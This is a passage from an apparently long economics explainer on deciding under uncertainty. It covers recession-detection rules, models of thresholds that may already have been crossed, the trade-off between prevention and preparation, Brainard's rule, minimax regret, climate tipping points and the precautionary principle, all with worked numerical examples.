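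Michaillat compared 34 methods of choosing among the classifiers that fitted past data. The seven methods that favoured the earliest first warnings ranked last, mainly because the classifiers they selected reacted so strongly to the 2023–2024 slowdown. Classifiers with the most consistent timing handled the slowdown best but were slow to reach certainty in several real recessions. Choosing the classifier that had reached certainty soonest in past recessions worked best overall.

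After the false alarm, the method switched to a classifier that does not classify the slowdown as a recession. It put the probability of a recession at zero in August 2026. But its thresholds are now only 0.06 percentage points apart, at 0.47 and 0.53, and its indicator peaked at 0.47 during the slowdown, so a slightly sharper slowdown could set off another false alarm.

In *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, Sikand and Zhang (2026) applied a similar method to American GDP figures as first published, rather than to labour-market data. They selected two classifiers for precision, requiring the standard deviation of detection delays to be less than three months. These two identified all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021, on average about three months after they began. They gave no signal between 2022 and 2025, so they avoided the false alarm that the labour-market rules raised during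 that period's slowdown. However, Sikand and Zhang chose the classifiers using the same 12 recessions. One classifier also signals a recession when smoothed GDP falls by only about 0.15 percent, and an ordinary error in a first release could be larger than that.

A rule that works in one country can fail in another. In Japan, where unemployment changes little over the business cycle, the Sahm rule detected only 4 of 11 recessions between 1970 and 2021. Sikand and Zhang then fitted new rules to Japanese unemployment and vacancies, and these detected all 11 with almost no delay on average. But the researchers chose the rules from 95,832 indicators to match those same 11 recessions, so the next one is likely to take longer to detect.

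## When the threshold may already have been crossed

Unemployment figures reveal a recession within months, but some thresholds can be crossed without even a noisy indicator until the harm arrives. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which its melting will speed up dramatically, perhaps as early as the 1970s. Biologists speak of an extinction debt when past loss of habitat has doomed species that are still alive. In these cases the only evidence is that no harm has appeared yet, and a government has to decide how much that should reassure it.

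### What a quiet past proves

Economists have mostly relied on two kinds of model, which give opposite answers. In one, the unknown-threshold model, harm begins as soon as the threshold is crossed. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Murray Kemp, who in 1976 studied how to eat a cake of unknown size. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel later applied it to groundwater, where pumping too much lets seawater in.

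Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the stock of pollution has reached 40 without harm. The threshold must then lie above 40, so every level up to 40 is safe, but the chance that the next unit crosses it has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 60. A government often does best to hold the stock at 40, because adding to it risks crossing the threshold and reducing it gives up income for no gain in safety.

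In a hazard-rate model, the yearly chance of a catastrophe depends on the current state of the system. If the chance is 2 percent a year, fifty years without a catastrophe do not change next year's chance. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 87 percent, and over a long enough period it approaches certainty. Policy can postpone or soften the event but cannot rule it out. Frederick van der Ploeg and Aart de Zeeuw, for example, assume in their 2017 climate model that the catastrophe will eventually happen and study how to prepare for it.

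Each model therefore contains an assumption about the past. In the first, if no effects have appeared so far, the threshold has not been crossed, so there is no reason to prepare for delayed effects of an earlier crossing. The second model assumes the threshold has already been crossed, which leaves nothing to prevent. Choosing between the models for mathematical convenience therefore also decides much of the policy.

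### A breach whose effects come later

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) connects the two models by adding a delay. A planner controls a stock, such as greenhouse gas in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in a pandemic. Adding to the stock brings benefits now. If the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, a catastrophe becomes unavoidable, but it arrives only after a random delay. The planner can observe the catastrophe but not the crossing of the threshold.

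They illustrate this with a skater on thin ice, where the first crack represents crossing the threshold. The skater can still turn back while the ice holds, and the damage depends on how far the skater is from shore when the ice breaks.

Every new record for the stock is an experiment whose result may take years to appear. The legacy is the probability that past experiments have already caused a breach, given that no catastrophe has arrived so far:

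legacy = 1 − (chance that the threshold lies above the record) ÷ (chance of no catastrophe by now)

Both probabilities on the right are the initial ones, from before any experiment. The legacy depends on the timing of past experiments as well as their size. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that the last big increase in the stock would cross the threshold, and that the effects of a breach arrive at a rate of 20 percent a year. If the increase happened ten years ago, the legacy is now about 0.05. If it happened last year, the legacy is 0.26, although the stock is the same.

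The older models are the two extreme cases. As the delay approaches zero, so does the legacy, which gives the unknown-threshold model. If the planner knows that the threshold has been crossed, the legacy is one and the catastrophe arrives at a fixed rate.

### When a higher legacy makes the planner bolder

Liski and Salanié's results depend on two reference levels of the stock. The no-breach level is the level at which a planner who knew that no breach had happened yet would stop adding to the stock. The known-breach level is the stock that a planner who knew a breach had happened would want to have when the catastrophe arrived. Which level is higher determines how a real planner, who doesn't know whether a breach has happened, should respond to the legacy.

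To see why, consider one more unit of stock, added when the stock is at its record. If there has been no breach, the unit might cause one. If there has been a breach, the unit cannot cause it but may make the catastrophe worse. Write π for the legacy, h for the chance that the unit crosses the threshold if nothing has crossed it yet, and m for the amount the unit adds to the loss from a catastrophe that is already on its way. With λ for the rate at which effects arrive and r for the discount rate, the planner should stop where

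gain from one more unit = λ ÷ (λ + r) × [(1 − π) × h × whole loss + π × m]

The fraction λ ÷ (λ + r) accounts for the delay, because a later loss counts for less. It is 0.8 when λ is 20 percent and r is 5 percent. The first term in the brackets is the reason for prevention, and the second is the reason for preparation. A higher legacy moves weight from the first term to the second, so its effect on policy depends on which term is larger.

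The next table uses invented numbers. The whole loss is 5 and h is 0.1, so the unit's expected cost as a possible cause of a breach is 0.5. The entries are the values in the brackets before discounting.

| Loss the unit adds to a catastrophe on its way (m) | Legacy 0.3 | Legacy 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

If a smaller stock would do little to soften the catastrophe (upper row), a higher legacy reduces the harm from adding to the stock, so the planner becomes bolder. If a smaller stock would soften it a great deal (lower row), a higher legacy makes the planner more cautious.

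Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers the bold case, in which the no-breach level is the lower of the two levels. If the stock starts low, the best policy never reduces it. The stock rises and stops between the two levels, and it stops higher if the legacy at that point is higher. They call this fatalism, because if the catastrophe is probably coming and little can soften it, the planner may as well enjoy the benefits until it arrives.

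One illustration of the theorem is a pandemic in which too many infections might, after a delay, cause the health system to break down. The planner gives economic output a high weight relative to deaths. Infections start at 32 in the model's units, the no-breach level is 50 and the known-breach level is 110. Simulated planners who begin with a higher legacy let infections rise further before they stop. The legacy also rises during this time because the planner keeps running new experiments. In a second illustration, about a limit on total carbon emissions, fatalism has no bound. Above a critical legacy, the planner keeps emitting at the maximum rate forever and is certain to cause the breach.

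### Why policy can tighten and later relax

The second theorem covers the cautious case, in which the known-breach level is the lower one because damage rises steeply with the stock. A planner with a high legacy may then cut the stock sharply so that the catastrophe, if it comes, does less harm. While the stock stays below its old record, there are no new experiments, and each month without a catastrophe lowers the legacy. The reason for the cut gradually disappears, and the planner lets the stock rise again.

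The rise back to the old record carries no new risk of a breach, because the stock has been there before. If the record was already above the no-breach level, the planner returns to the record and stops. If it was below, the planner continues up to the no-breach level. The final level does not depend on the legacy, which affects only how deep the cut is and how long it lasts. (The theorem assumes that the planner does not end up pushing the stock so high that a breach is certain.)

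In the matching pandemic simulation, the planner puts more weight on deaths and starts with infections at 230. The best policy is a complete lockdown at first, even if the legacy is only 0.1. With a legacy of 0.9, the lockdown lasts longer and the recovery is slower, but infections eventually return to 230. The lockdown was right given the legacy at the time, and relaxing it later does not admit a mistake, because the quiet months since have lowered the legacy.

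In the carbon illustration, suppose each unit of emissions brings a benefit of 1 and adds 2 to the loss from a catastrophe, and the delay factor is 0.8. Once the stock is above the no-breach level, the planner should reduce it if the legacy, π, is above 0.625, because π × 0.8 × 2 is then greater than the benefit of 1. If the legacy is below 0.625, the planner should hold the stock where it is.

Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why similar Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. They read the argument by Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, that the virus was essentially uncontainable as a belief in a high legacy, and the strict early measures in Finland and Norway as a belief in a low one. By late 2022, exposure to the virus had converged, and excess deaths over three years were comparable.

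The comparison illustrates the model but does not test it. A high legacy leads to leniency only in the bold case, where the best policy may stop infections from growing but never reduces them. In the cautious case, the best response to a high legacy is a stricter lockdown, the opposite of what Sweden chose. The model can therefore fit either policy, depending on how a country weighs deaths against output and how much worse a breakdown becomes with each further infection.

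### Legacy and the precautionary principle

Guillouet and Martimort developed a similar model at the same time. In *Acting in the Darkness*, a breach raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends all income. A smaller stock would not reduce that loss, so a planner who is sure the threshold has already been breached has no reason for restraint. This puts their model on the bold side of Liski and Salanié's division.

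Their numerical example compares two planners who would each choose an action of 2.0 if they ignored the threshold. The first knows that the threshold lies ahead, at a stock of 10, and starts cautiously at 0.59. The second thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the breach has already happened, and otherwise faces the same threshold at 10, so starts at 1.85. The effects of a breach would arrive quickly, so each period without them is strong evidence that no breach has happened. After about five periods, the second planner's legacy has fallen to 0.06, and this planner becomes more cautious than the first because less distance to the threshold remains. The second planner stays more cautious until their stock reaches 10, after about 18 periods. A breach is then certain, so they raise their action to 2.0. The first planner's stock does not reach 10 until about period 25.

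So far the planner remembers everything and reasons correctly. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) instead models a series of officials who each hold office briefly. Each starts with the same fixed estimate of the chance that the threshold has already been crossed, and ignores any quiet years that have followed. If that estimate is too high, officials act too boldly because they see less left to protect. They also ignore that going slowly makes a quiet period last longer and reveal more before the stock gets near the threshold.

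A constitution cannot list the right action for every situation, but it can cap early actions. Guillouet and Martimort show that a cap raises welfare if officials overrate the chance that the threshold has already been crossed, and if a threshold still ahead would be either very near or very far away. They do not prove this for distances in between. They present the result as a foundation for the precautionary principle, which they treat as a constraint on officials who cannot be trusted to update their beliefs. If officials underrate the chance of a past breach, the same reasoning can favour a minimum level of activity instead. An independent agency with a long memory would have less need for such blunt rules.

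The 2024 version of *Acting in the Darkness* connects the principle to a different failure. Guillouet and Martimort suppose that officials see the current stock but cannot detect whether a predecessor departed from the expected path. Each official then assumes that earlier actions were low and a breach is unlikely, and acts more cautiously than the best plan requires. This caution is a self-sustaining mistake, though their simulations suggest that the resulting loss is small. A precautionary cap may therefore be valuable if officials wrongly believe it is too late, but it adds nothing if they are already too cautious.

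### Choosing between prevention and preparation

The legacy can also guide a choice between two programmes. In the worked example, suppose the government puts the chance of a past breach at 0.30, and the effects of a breach arrive at a rate of 20 percent a year, which means a chance of about 18 percent in any one year. If π is the legacy at the start and the stock sets no new record, then after t quiet years

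legacy = π × e^(−λt) ÷ (π × e^(−λt) + 1 − π)

This is Bayes' rule, with the absence of visible harm as the evidence. Among 1,000 such situations, 300 would begin with a breach and 700 without one. After five years, the harm would have appeared in about 190 of the 300. That leaves 110 breaches among the 810 situations with no visible harm, so the legacy, or the probability that the threshold has already been crossed, is about 0.14.

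Each programme costs 1 percent of GDP, and a breach causes a loss of 5 percent. Preparation avoids 4 percentage points of that loss if a breach has already happened, which has probability π, so its expected benefit is 4 × π. Prevention helps only if there has been no breach yet. In that case, it stops a further rise in the stock that would have a 30 percent chance of causing one, so its expected benefit is 0.3 × 5 × (1 − π), or 1.5 × (1 − π).

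| Quiet years | Legacy | Value of preparation | Value of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.42 |

At the start, preparation is worth more than prevention, by 1.20 to 1.05. Prevention becomes the better choice once the legacy falls to about 0.27, which takes eight months, and after five quiet years it leads by 1.30 to 0.54. If a new minister, like the forgetful officials in Guillouet and Martimort's model, then reset the legacy to 0.30, they would buy preparation even though prevention was worth more than twice as much.

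Preparation covers its cost when the legacy is above 0.25, and prevention does when the legacy is below a third. Between these levels both programmes cover their costs, so a government that can afford to spend 2 percent of GDP should fund both. If its price of fiscal space were 1.4, however, neither programme would cover its cost at a legacy of 0.30.

The comparison greatly undervalues durable preparation because it ignores what that preparation would be worth in a future breach. Ignoring this is reasonable for a vaccine stock that will soon expire, but not for a hospital wing. If the preparation lasts and would also avoid 4 of the loss from a future breach, its value at a legacy of 0.14 rises from 0.54 to about 1.58, making it better than prevention again. Prevention then becomes the better choice only when the legacy falls below 0.07, after nearly nine quiet years.

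The result also depends on how quickly effects appear. If they arrive at 5 percent a year instead of 20, five quiet years lower the legacy only from 0.30 to 0.25. If they arrive at 50 percent a year, it falls to 0.03. The formula also assumes that the harm is as likely to appear in the first year after a breach as in any later one. If it could not appear for at least ten years, the legacy would still be 0.30 after five quiet years. Before a minister cites a quiet period as reassurance, someone should ask how soon the harm would have appeared. The starting figure of 0.30 also needs to be justified, and a government averse to ambiguity about the threshold may not want to rely on any single number.

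### Whether a likely past breach makes prevention pointless

Opponents of costly prevention sometimes argue that the damage is already done, and they are partly right. At a legacy of 0.60, the prevention programme in the example is worth only 0.60, less than its cost of 1. If a breach is certain, the programme is worth nothing.

But the argument needs more than "likely", because the cut-off depends on what a future breach would cost. In the example, prevention stops paying at a legacy of one third. If a future breach would cost 50 percent of GDP instead of 5, prevention would be worth 15 × (1 − π) and would pay until the legacy reached 0.93. A government could then think a past breach very probable and still be right to spend on preventing a future one.

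The argument also fails if the same spending reduces the damage from a catastrophe that is already under way. For example, measures that reduce infections make a breakdown of the health system both less likely and less deadly. If the prevention programme also reduced the loss from a past breach by 2, in addition to its other effect, it would be worth 1.5 × (1 − π) + 2π, or 1.5 + 0.5π, which rises with the legacy. This is Liski and Salanié's cautious case, in which believing that it may be too late is a reason to do more.

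Giving up on prevention because the threshold may already have been crossed can also cause the crossing. If a government with a legacy of 0.30 lets the stock rise and accepts the 30 percent chance of a new breach, its legacy rises to 0.51 (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30). Prevention against the next rise will then look even less worthwhile. By repeating this reasoning, the government can cause a breach even though the threshold had probably not been crossed when it started.

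Prevention that is not worth buying today may become worth buying later, even if its cost and effectiveness stay the same. A legacy of 0.60 falls to one third after about five and a half quiet years, provided that the stock does not exceed its previous peak. A government that rejects prevention because of a high legacy should therefore set a date to reconsider it, and avoid dismantling anything it would need to start again.

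## How much to spend when effects and probabilities are uncertain

The programme in the worked example has a fixed size, so the government only has to decide whether and when to buy it. With many other measures, the government also chooses how much to spend. It can stock vaccine for a tenth of the population or for everyone, or support a weak economy with 1 percent of GDP or 3 percent. For these measures, it has to decide whether uncertainty is a reason to spend more or less than its best estimate suggests.

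### When only the best estimate matters

Suppose forecasters expect output to be 2 percent below normal, and each 1 percent of GDP in public spending raises output by 1 percent. The government measures its loss by the square of the remaining gap, so a gap twice as large is four times as bad, and overshooting is as bad as undershooting by the same amount. If the forecast is certain, the government should spend 2 percent of GDP.

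It should spend the same amount if the forecast is uncertain. If the shortfall is equally likely to be 1 or 3, spending 2 leaves a miss of 1 either way, for a loss of 1. Spending 3 leaves a miss of 2 or of nothing, for an average loss of 2. If the shortfall could be 0 or 4, the loss from spending 2 rises to 4, but any other amount is still worse. In general:

expected loss = (expected shortfall − effect of the spending)² + variance of the shortfall

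Spending does not change the variance, so the government can ignore the variance when deciding how much to spend. Economists call this result certainty equivalence. Where it holds, a finance ministry needs a good central forecast, corrected for any noise in the first figures, but not its margin of error.

A threshold is enough to make certainty equivalence fail. Suppose damage rises sharply once output is more than 3 percent below normal, and the central forecast is 2 percent below. If the forecast is certain, the probability of crossing the threshold is zero. If the forecast error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability is 0.16, and with a standard deviation of 2 points it is 0.31. The value of extra spending therefore differs across the three cases, even though the central forecast is the same.

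### An uncertain policy effect

Certainty equivalence also fails when the government does not know how well its spending works. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that the best policy then differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, gives a simple derivation. Let x be the expected shortfall and s the amount spent. Each unit of spending closes k units of the shortfall on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Then

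expected loss = (x − ks)² + σ²s² + variance of the shortfall

The second term is new. It is the uncertainty that the spending itself creates, and it grows with the square of the amount spent. The loss is smallest where k(x − ks) = σ²s, which gives

best spending = kx ÷ (k² + σ²)

With an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this is x ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent of the full response. A government that expects a shortfall of 2 should spend 1.6. Its expected loss is then 0.80, compared with 1.00 if it spends the full 2. Both figures leave out the variance of the shortfall, which is the same whatever the government spends. The last 0.4 is not worth spending because it closes a gap that is already small on average, while adding at least as much risk as the same amount spent earlier.

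| Standard deviation of the effect (average effect 1) | Best spending, as a share of the full response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |

Under Brainard's rule, the government should spend less when the effect of spending is uncertain, but it should still spend something. Even when the standard deviation of the effect is as large as its average, the government should spend half of what it would if the effect were certain.

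The derivation assumes that errors about the shortfall and errors about the policy effect are unrelated. If spending works better when the slump is deeper, as DeLong and Summers argue for slumps with interest rates at zero, the government should spend more. The formula then adds the covariance between the shortfall and the effect to kx. With a standard deviation of 1 for the shortfall and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.25 and the best spending rises from 1.6 to 1.8. For a programme that works worst when the need is greatest, such as an aid office that a large flood would overwhelm, a correlation of −0.5 lowers the best spending from 1.6 to 1.4. Barlevy also cites later models in which the best response is stronger under uncertainty than under certainty.

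### Errors that are easier to correct in one direction

A government may also find it easier to correct one kind of mistake than the other. Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound*, studied this problem when the Federal Reserve was considering its first interest-rate increase after years near zero. If it raised rates too early and the economy weakened, it could not cut them far before reaching zero again, whereas if it raised them too late and inflation picked up, it could raise them further. It could also buy bonds to support the economy, but the effects were less certain. By Brainard's reasoning, it would therefore use that tool sparingly, so bond purchases could not fully replace rate cuts.

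The model uses the natural rate of interest, the rate that keeps output at its sustainable level and inflation on target. When the natural rate is positive, the central bank can match it. When it is negative, the central bank cannot cut below zero, and output falls short. Suppose the forecast for next year's natural rate is 1 percent. If that forecast is certain, the central bank can set its rate at 1 percent. If the natural rate is equally likely to be −1 or 3 percent, the central bank's rate will be too high by an average of 0.5 percentage points. If it is equally likely to be −3 or 5 percent, the average is 1.5 points. Greater uncertainty therefore worsens the expected outcome even when the forecast is unchanged, so the central bank should keep rates lower today. How high the natural rate might go does not matter, because the central bank can always raise its own rate to match.

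Low interest rates today help in two ways. Households and firms that fear a slump next year spend less and raise prices less now, and a lower rate offsets this. Output and inflation also persist, so raising them today makes it less likely that the central bank's interest rate will hit zero later.

Evans and colleagues tested each mechanism in a separate model with conditions from early 2015, comparing the best policy with a naive one that reacts to current conditions but assumes no further shocks. The median first increase came later under the best policy than under the naive one, by two quarters in the model based on expectations and three in the model based on momentum. The benefit differed much more. The best policy cut the expected loss by two thirds in the expectations model, but only from 0.28 to 0.27 in the momentum model.

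Delaying a rate increase is right only if the central bank can raise rates quickly later, and the models assume that doing so causes no harm. Evans and colleagues thought that modest increases would probably be enough to control inflation. Experience after 2021 weakens that premise, because inflation rose far above target and the Federal Reserve raised its rate by more than five percentage points in about sixteen months.

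### What carries over to public spending

A government should also lean towards the mistake that is easier to correct. Suppose the best estimate of the spending needed is 2 percent of GDP. Each percentage point of underspending causes a loss of 3 and each point of overspending causes a loss of 1, the same ratio as between a missed breach and a false alarm in the worked example. An extra unit of spending is worthwhile if the chance that it is needed is above 25 percent. The government should therefore spend the amount that has a 75 percent chance of being enough, which is more than its best estimate.

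The next table assumes that the need follows a normal distribution around 2, and changes the cost of spending too much.

| Cost of one point too much (one point too little costs 3) | Best spending, standard deviation 1 | Best spending, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

When interest rates are near zero and public debt is low, more uncertainty probably calls for more spending, because the central bank can cool an overheated economy more easily than it can revive a weak one. It may call for less spending when the government is close to the debt limit.

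The central bank in Evans and colleagues' models can reverse a mistake by changing its rate at the next meeting. A government that has borrowed too much can reduce its debt only through years of higher taxes or lower spending, and if it has crossed its debt limit, it may not have that long. It therefore has to consider how bad the outcome could be both if it spends too much and if it spends too little, whereas the central bank could ignore one of its two risks.

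Spending too little can also push the government toward the debt limit, because a deeper slump may raise the debt ratio by more than the spending would.

### When no probability can be defended

The rules so far require probabilities. Under ambiguity, no single probability is defensible, perhaps because nothing similar has happened before or because experts disagree about how the system works. The first step is to check whether the range of credible estimates includes the break-even probability, because if it doesn't, the ambiguity doesn't affect the decision. In the worked example, the break-even probability is 0.40 when the government will know the truth after a year. The government should therefore spend now if every credible estimate lies between 0.45 and 0.80, and should not if they all lie between 0.05 and 0.20.

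Barlevy discusses two decision rules that don't require probabilities. The worst-case rule, proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage considered this unduly pessimistic and suggested minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result possible in the same circumstances.

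The table gives total losses in the worked example, in percent of GDP, with the truth known after a year.

| | Loss if no breach | Loss if breach | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wait a year, then spend only if there is a breach | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Never spend | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Spending now has a maximum regret of 1, the cost of a false alarm. Waiting has a maximum regret of 1.5, the cost of delay. Spending now is therefore the choice under the minimax regret rule. In this example, the rule compares the cost of the programme with the cost of delay. It needs no stated probability, but it leads to the same decision as assuming that a breach has a probability of 0.5.

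A government often has some idea of the odds, and can apply the worst-case rule to a range of probabilities. If the probability lies anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected loss from spending now, 1 + p, is at most 1.5. The expected loss from waiting, 3.5p, is at most 1.75, so spending now is again better. Only the top of the range affects this result. If the range ended at 0.35, the figures would be 1.35 and 1.23, and the government should wait. Anyone who uses this rule should therefore be able to defend the upper end of the range. One way to choose it, which Barlevy describes, is to exclude models that past data would clearly reject.

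The regret rule can also give a different answer when the government applies it to the range of probabilities. At a probability of 0.1, spending now has an expected loss 0.75 higher than waiting. At 0.5, waiting has an expected loss 0.25 higher than spending now. Waiting therefore has the smaller maximum regret if the government compares its choice with the best plan for each probability, rather than with what it would have done had it known the truth. A minister who cites minimax regret should say which comparison it is based on.

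Economists disagree about whether to use such rules. According to Barlevy, Lars Svensson objects that very unlikely models can determine the policy. Barlevy replies that nobody can call a model unlikely without the missing probabilities. Christopher Sims objects that worst-case rules can violate the sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who prefers one option whatever turns out to be true should also prefer it before knowing the truth. Sims would have policymakers assign their own probabilities and minimise expected loss. Barlevy concludes that the choice between these approaches is a matter of taste. A minister would find it hard to justify public spending on that basis, which is a good reason to check whether several rules lead to the same decision.

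### When the doubt is about the programme or the debt limit

Worst-case reasoning has a reputation for favouring strong action. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found that worst-case monetary policies were more aggressive than ordinary ones in most cases, though not all. Barlevy shows that this depends on what the policymaker is unsure about. If the doubt is about the effect of the policy, as in Brainard's problem, and only its range is known, the worst-case rule is

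best spending = shortfall ÷ midpoint of the range of effects

provided that every effect in the range is positive. If the effect might be zero or negative, the rule is to do nothing. This can produce a sudden change. With a shortfall of 2 and an effect between 0.1 and 1.9, the midpoint is 1 and the government should spend 2. If the range widens slightly, to between −0.1 and 2.1, it should spend nothing. If every effect within each range were equally likely, Brainard's rule would lower spending only from 1.57 to 1.43.

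The same reversal can happen in the worked example. Suppose the probability of a breach still lies between 0.1 and 0.5, but the government also doubts that the programme will avoid the full loss of 4. The late programme always avoids five eighths as much as the early one, as before. The table gives the highest expected loss from each plan.

| Least that early spending might avoid | Spend now | Wait, then spend if there is a breach | Never spend |
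|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The worst-case rule favours spending now only if the government can be sure the programme will avoid a loss of at least about 2.7. If the programme might not work at all, the rule is never to spend, however well the programme would probably work.

Doubt about the debt limit can also reverse the decision. Suppose again that the programme certainly avoids 4 and that crossing the debt limit would cost 25 percent of GDP, but that borrowing 1 percent of GDP adds somewhere between 0 and 4 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. The price of fiscal space could then be as high as 1 + 0.04 × 25, or 2. At that price, the highest expected loss is 2.5 from spending now and 2.25 from waiting, because a government that waits borrows only if there is a breach. The worst-case rule favours spending now only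 if the price is sure to stay below 1.5.

Macroeconomic models show the same sensitivity. In a 2024 version of their study, Cattelan and Nandwa found that a cautious government responds more strongly to a slump when it doubts only its estimate of the output gap, although its debt then jumps in the short term. In the 2026 version, the government also doubts that its budget plans will be carried out as intended, and it responds less strongly.

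### How much ambiguity about a tipping point adds

Ambiguity aversion falls between relying on a single probability and planning for the worst case. It means giving extra weight to bad outcomes whose odds are poorly understood while still considering the others. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, measured its effect on the best carbon tax. They added a tipping point to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. Crossing the tipping point, which occurs at an unknown temperature, either makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide or slows the removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

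In Lemoine and Traeger's main cases, the possibility of a tipping point raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent. The best tax for 2015 was about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide without a tipping point and $13.50 to $14 with the most severe ones. Ambiguity aversion added much less. They compared a planner who treats unclear odds like any other risk with one who is extremely averse to them. For tipping points of medium severity, extreme aversion raised the tax by 6 percent in 2015 and by 7 to 12 percent in 2050. The increase was again small in *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016).

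Assumptions about where the threshold lies mattered more than aversion to ambiguity. In the main cases, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere up to 4.27°C of warming. When Lemoine and Traeger lowered this upper limit to 3°C, the best tax for 2015 rose to as much as $16.50, even for a planner with no aversion to ambiguity. A government in a similar position has more to gain from narrowing down where the threshold lies than from debating how much it dislikes uncertainty.

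Ambiguity aversion can raise or lower spending on prevention. It makes a planner care more about how well off society would be after a breach. When the chance of a breach is small, as it is in any one year in the climate model, spending money to reduce it further is attractive. When the chance is large and costly to reduce, the planner may prefer to keep the money for use after the breach, so ambiguity aversion can shift spending from prevention to preparation, as a high legacy does.

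Lemoine and Traeger also apply their reasoning to public debt. When a highly indebted state borrows more, investors are more likely to lose faith in it and demand much higher interest rates, which is a reason to borrow less. But if the state expects creditors to forgive part of its debt after such a crisis, as Greece's did in 2011, the extra debt costs it less in the crisis and it has less reason to limit its borrowing.

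Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, finds a larger effect. Uncertainty about the tipping point raises the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of emissions, by 12 to 50 percent. For tipping points below 2.5°C of warming, the increase is $20 to $40 per tonne. Titton's figure is larger because it measures the full effect of not knowing where the tipping point lies, by comparison with a planner who has complete information. Both of Lemoine and Traeger's planners lack that information, so their figure measures the effect of disliking the uncertainty. Discovering the tipping point early would reduce Titton's premium by only 9 percent, so the prospect of better science is a weak reason to delay cutting emissions.

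These results are for a tax that a government can adjust by a dollar at a time, so they do not provide a premium to add to any precautionary programme. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) likewise examines when concern about uncertainty leads to earlier climate policy, without assuming that it always does. It considers how this concern affects the value of research as well as the cost of climate change.

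### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to give governments a rule for acting under ambiguity. Henry and Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, trace it to the work of Hans Jonas and to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. The German principle distinguished catastrophic dangers, which a society must prevent regardless of cost, from lesser risks, which call for measures only if the risk and the harm are high enough. A 1984 conference on the North Sea concluded that coastal states must not wait for proof of harm before acting. The Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures, as a compromise with the United States, which opposed expensive measures without clear evidence.

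The most extreme form of the precautionary principle requires proof that an activity is harmless before anyone may begin or continue it. Henry and Henry reject this version, partly because it doesn't cover many decisions. For example, a government that decides not to invest in renewable energy isn't starting an activity that it could be asked to prove harmless, but its decision still has consequences.

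Henry and Henry describe a planner who is not precautionary as one who considers only measures whose effects have agreed probabilities, and they prove that this is not the best way to decide. One of their examples is a local authority that could save money by ignoring uncertain evidence of a health hazard in a school's building material. Suppose that replacing the material costs 1 and would avoid a harm of 10, and that the probability of harm is 0.15 under one theory and 0.40 under another. Replacement is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.1, so it is justified under both theories, but a planner who insisted on agreed probabilities would reject it. Gollier and colleagues base precaution on the prospect of learning more, whereas this argument applies even if nobody ever learns more.

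The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the principle rules out every option. Banning a new medicine until it is proven safe exposes patients to the disease it might have cured, so if a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the ban is forbidden too. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The worked example has the same problem, because worst-case reasoning supports spending now when applied to the breach and holding back when applied to the debt limit.

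Sunstein accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, which do not contradict themselves but also do not specify how much a government should spend.

Other philosophers have tried to keep a stronger principle by limiting where it applies. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits the worst-case rule to cases where there are no reliable probabilities, some options could end in an unacceptable outcome, and the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) requires consistency, so if weak evidence of a serious harm is enough to justify a precaution, equally weak evidence that the precaution would cause a serious harm must count against it. Sunstein also proposes a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but would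 still consider the cost of the precaution.

The worked example probably does not meet Gardiner's conditions. A loss of 5 percent of GDP is severe but not unacceptable as a collapse of the health system would be, and the 1 percent saved by not spending has other good uses. The government would do better to compare a rough range of probabilities with the break-even probability. Close to the debt limit, both spending and not spending could end in an unacceptable outcome, so Gardiner's rule does not settle the choice there either. The government can sometimes avoid this dilemma by paying for the programme with a tax or cuts elsewhere. It then protects itself against the breach without adding to its debt, and at worst it wastes 1 percent of GDP.

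## Spending at once, in stages or by trigger

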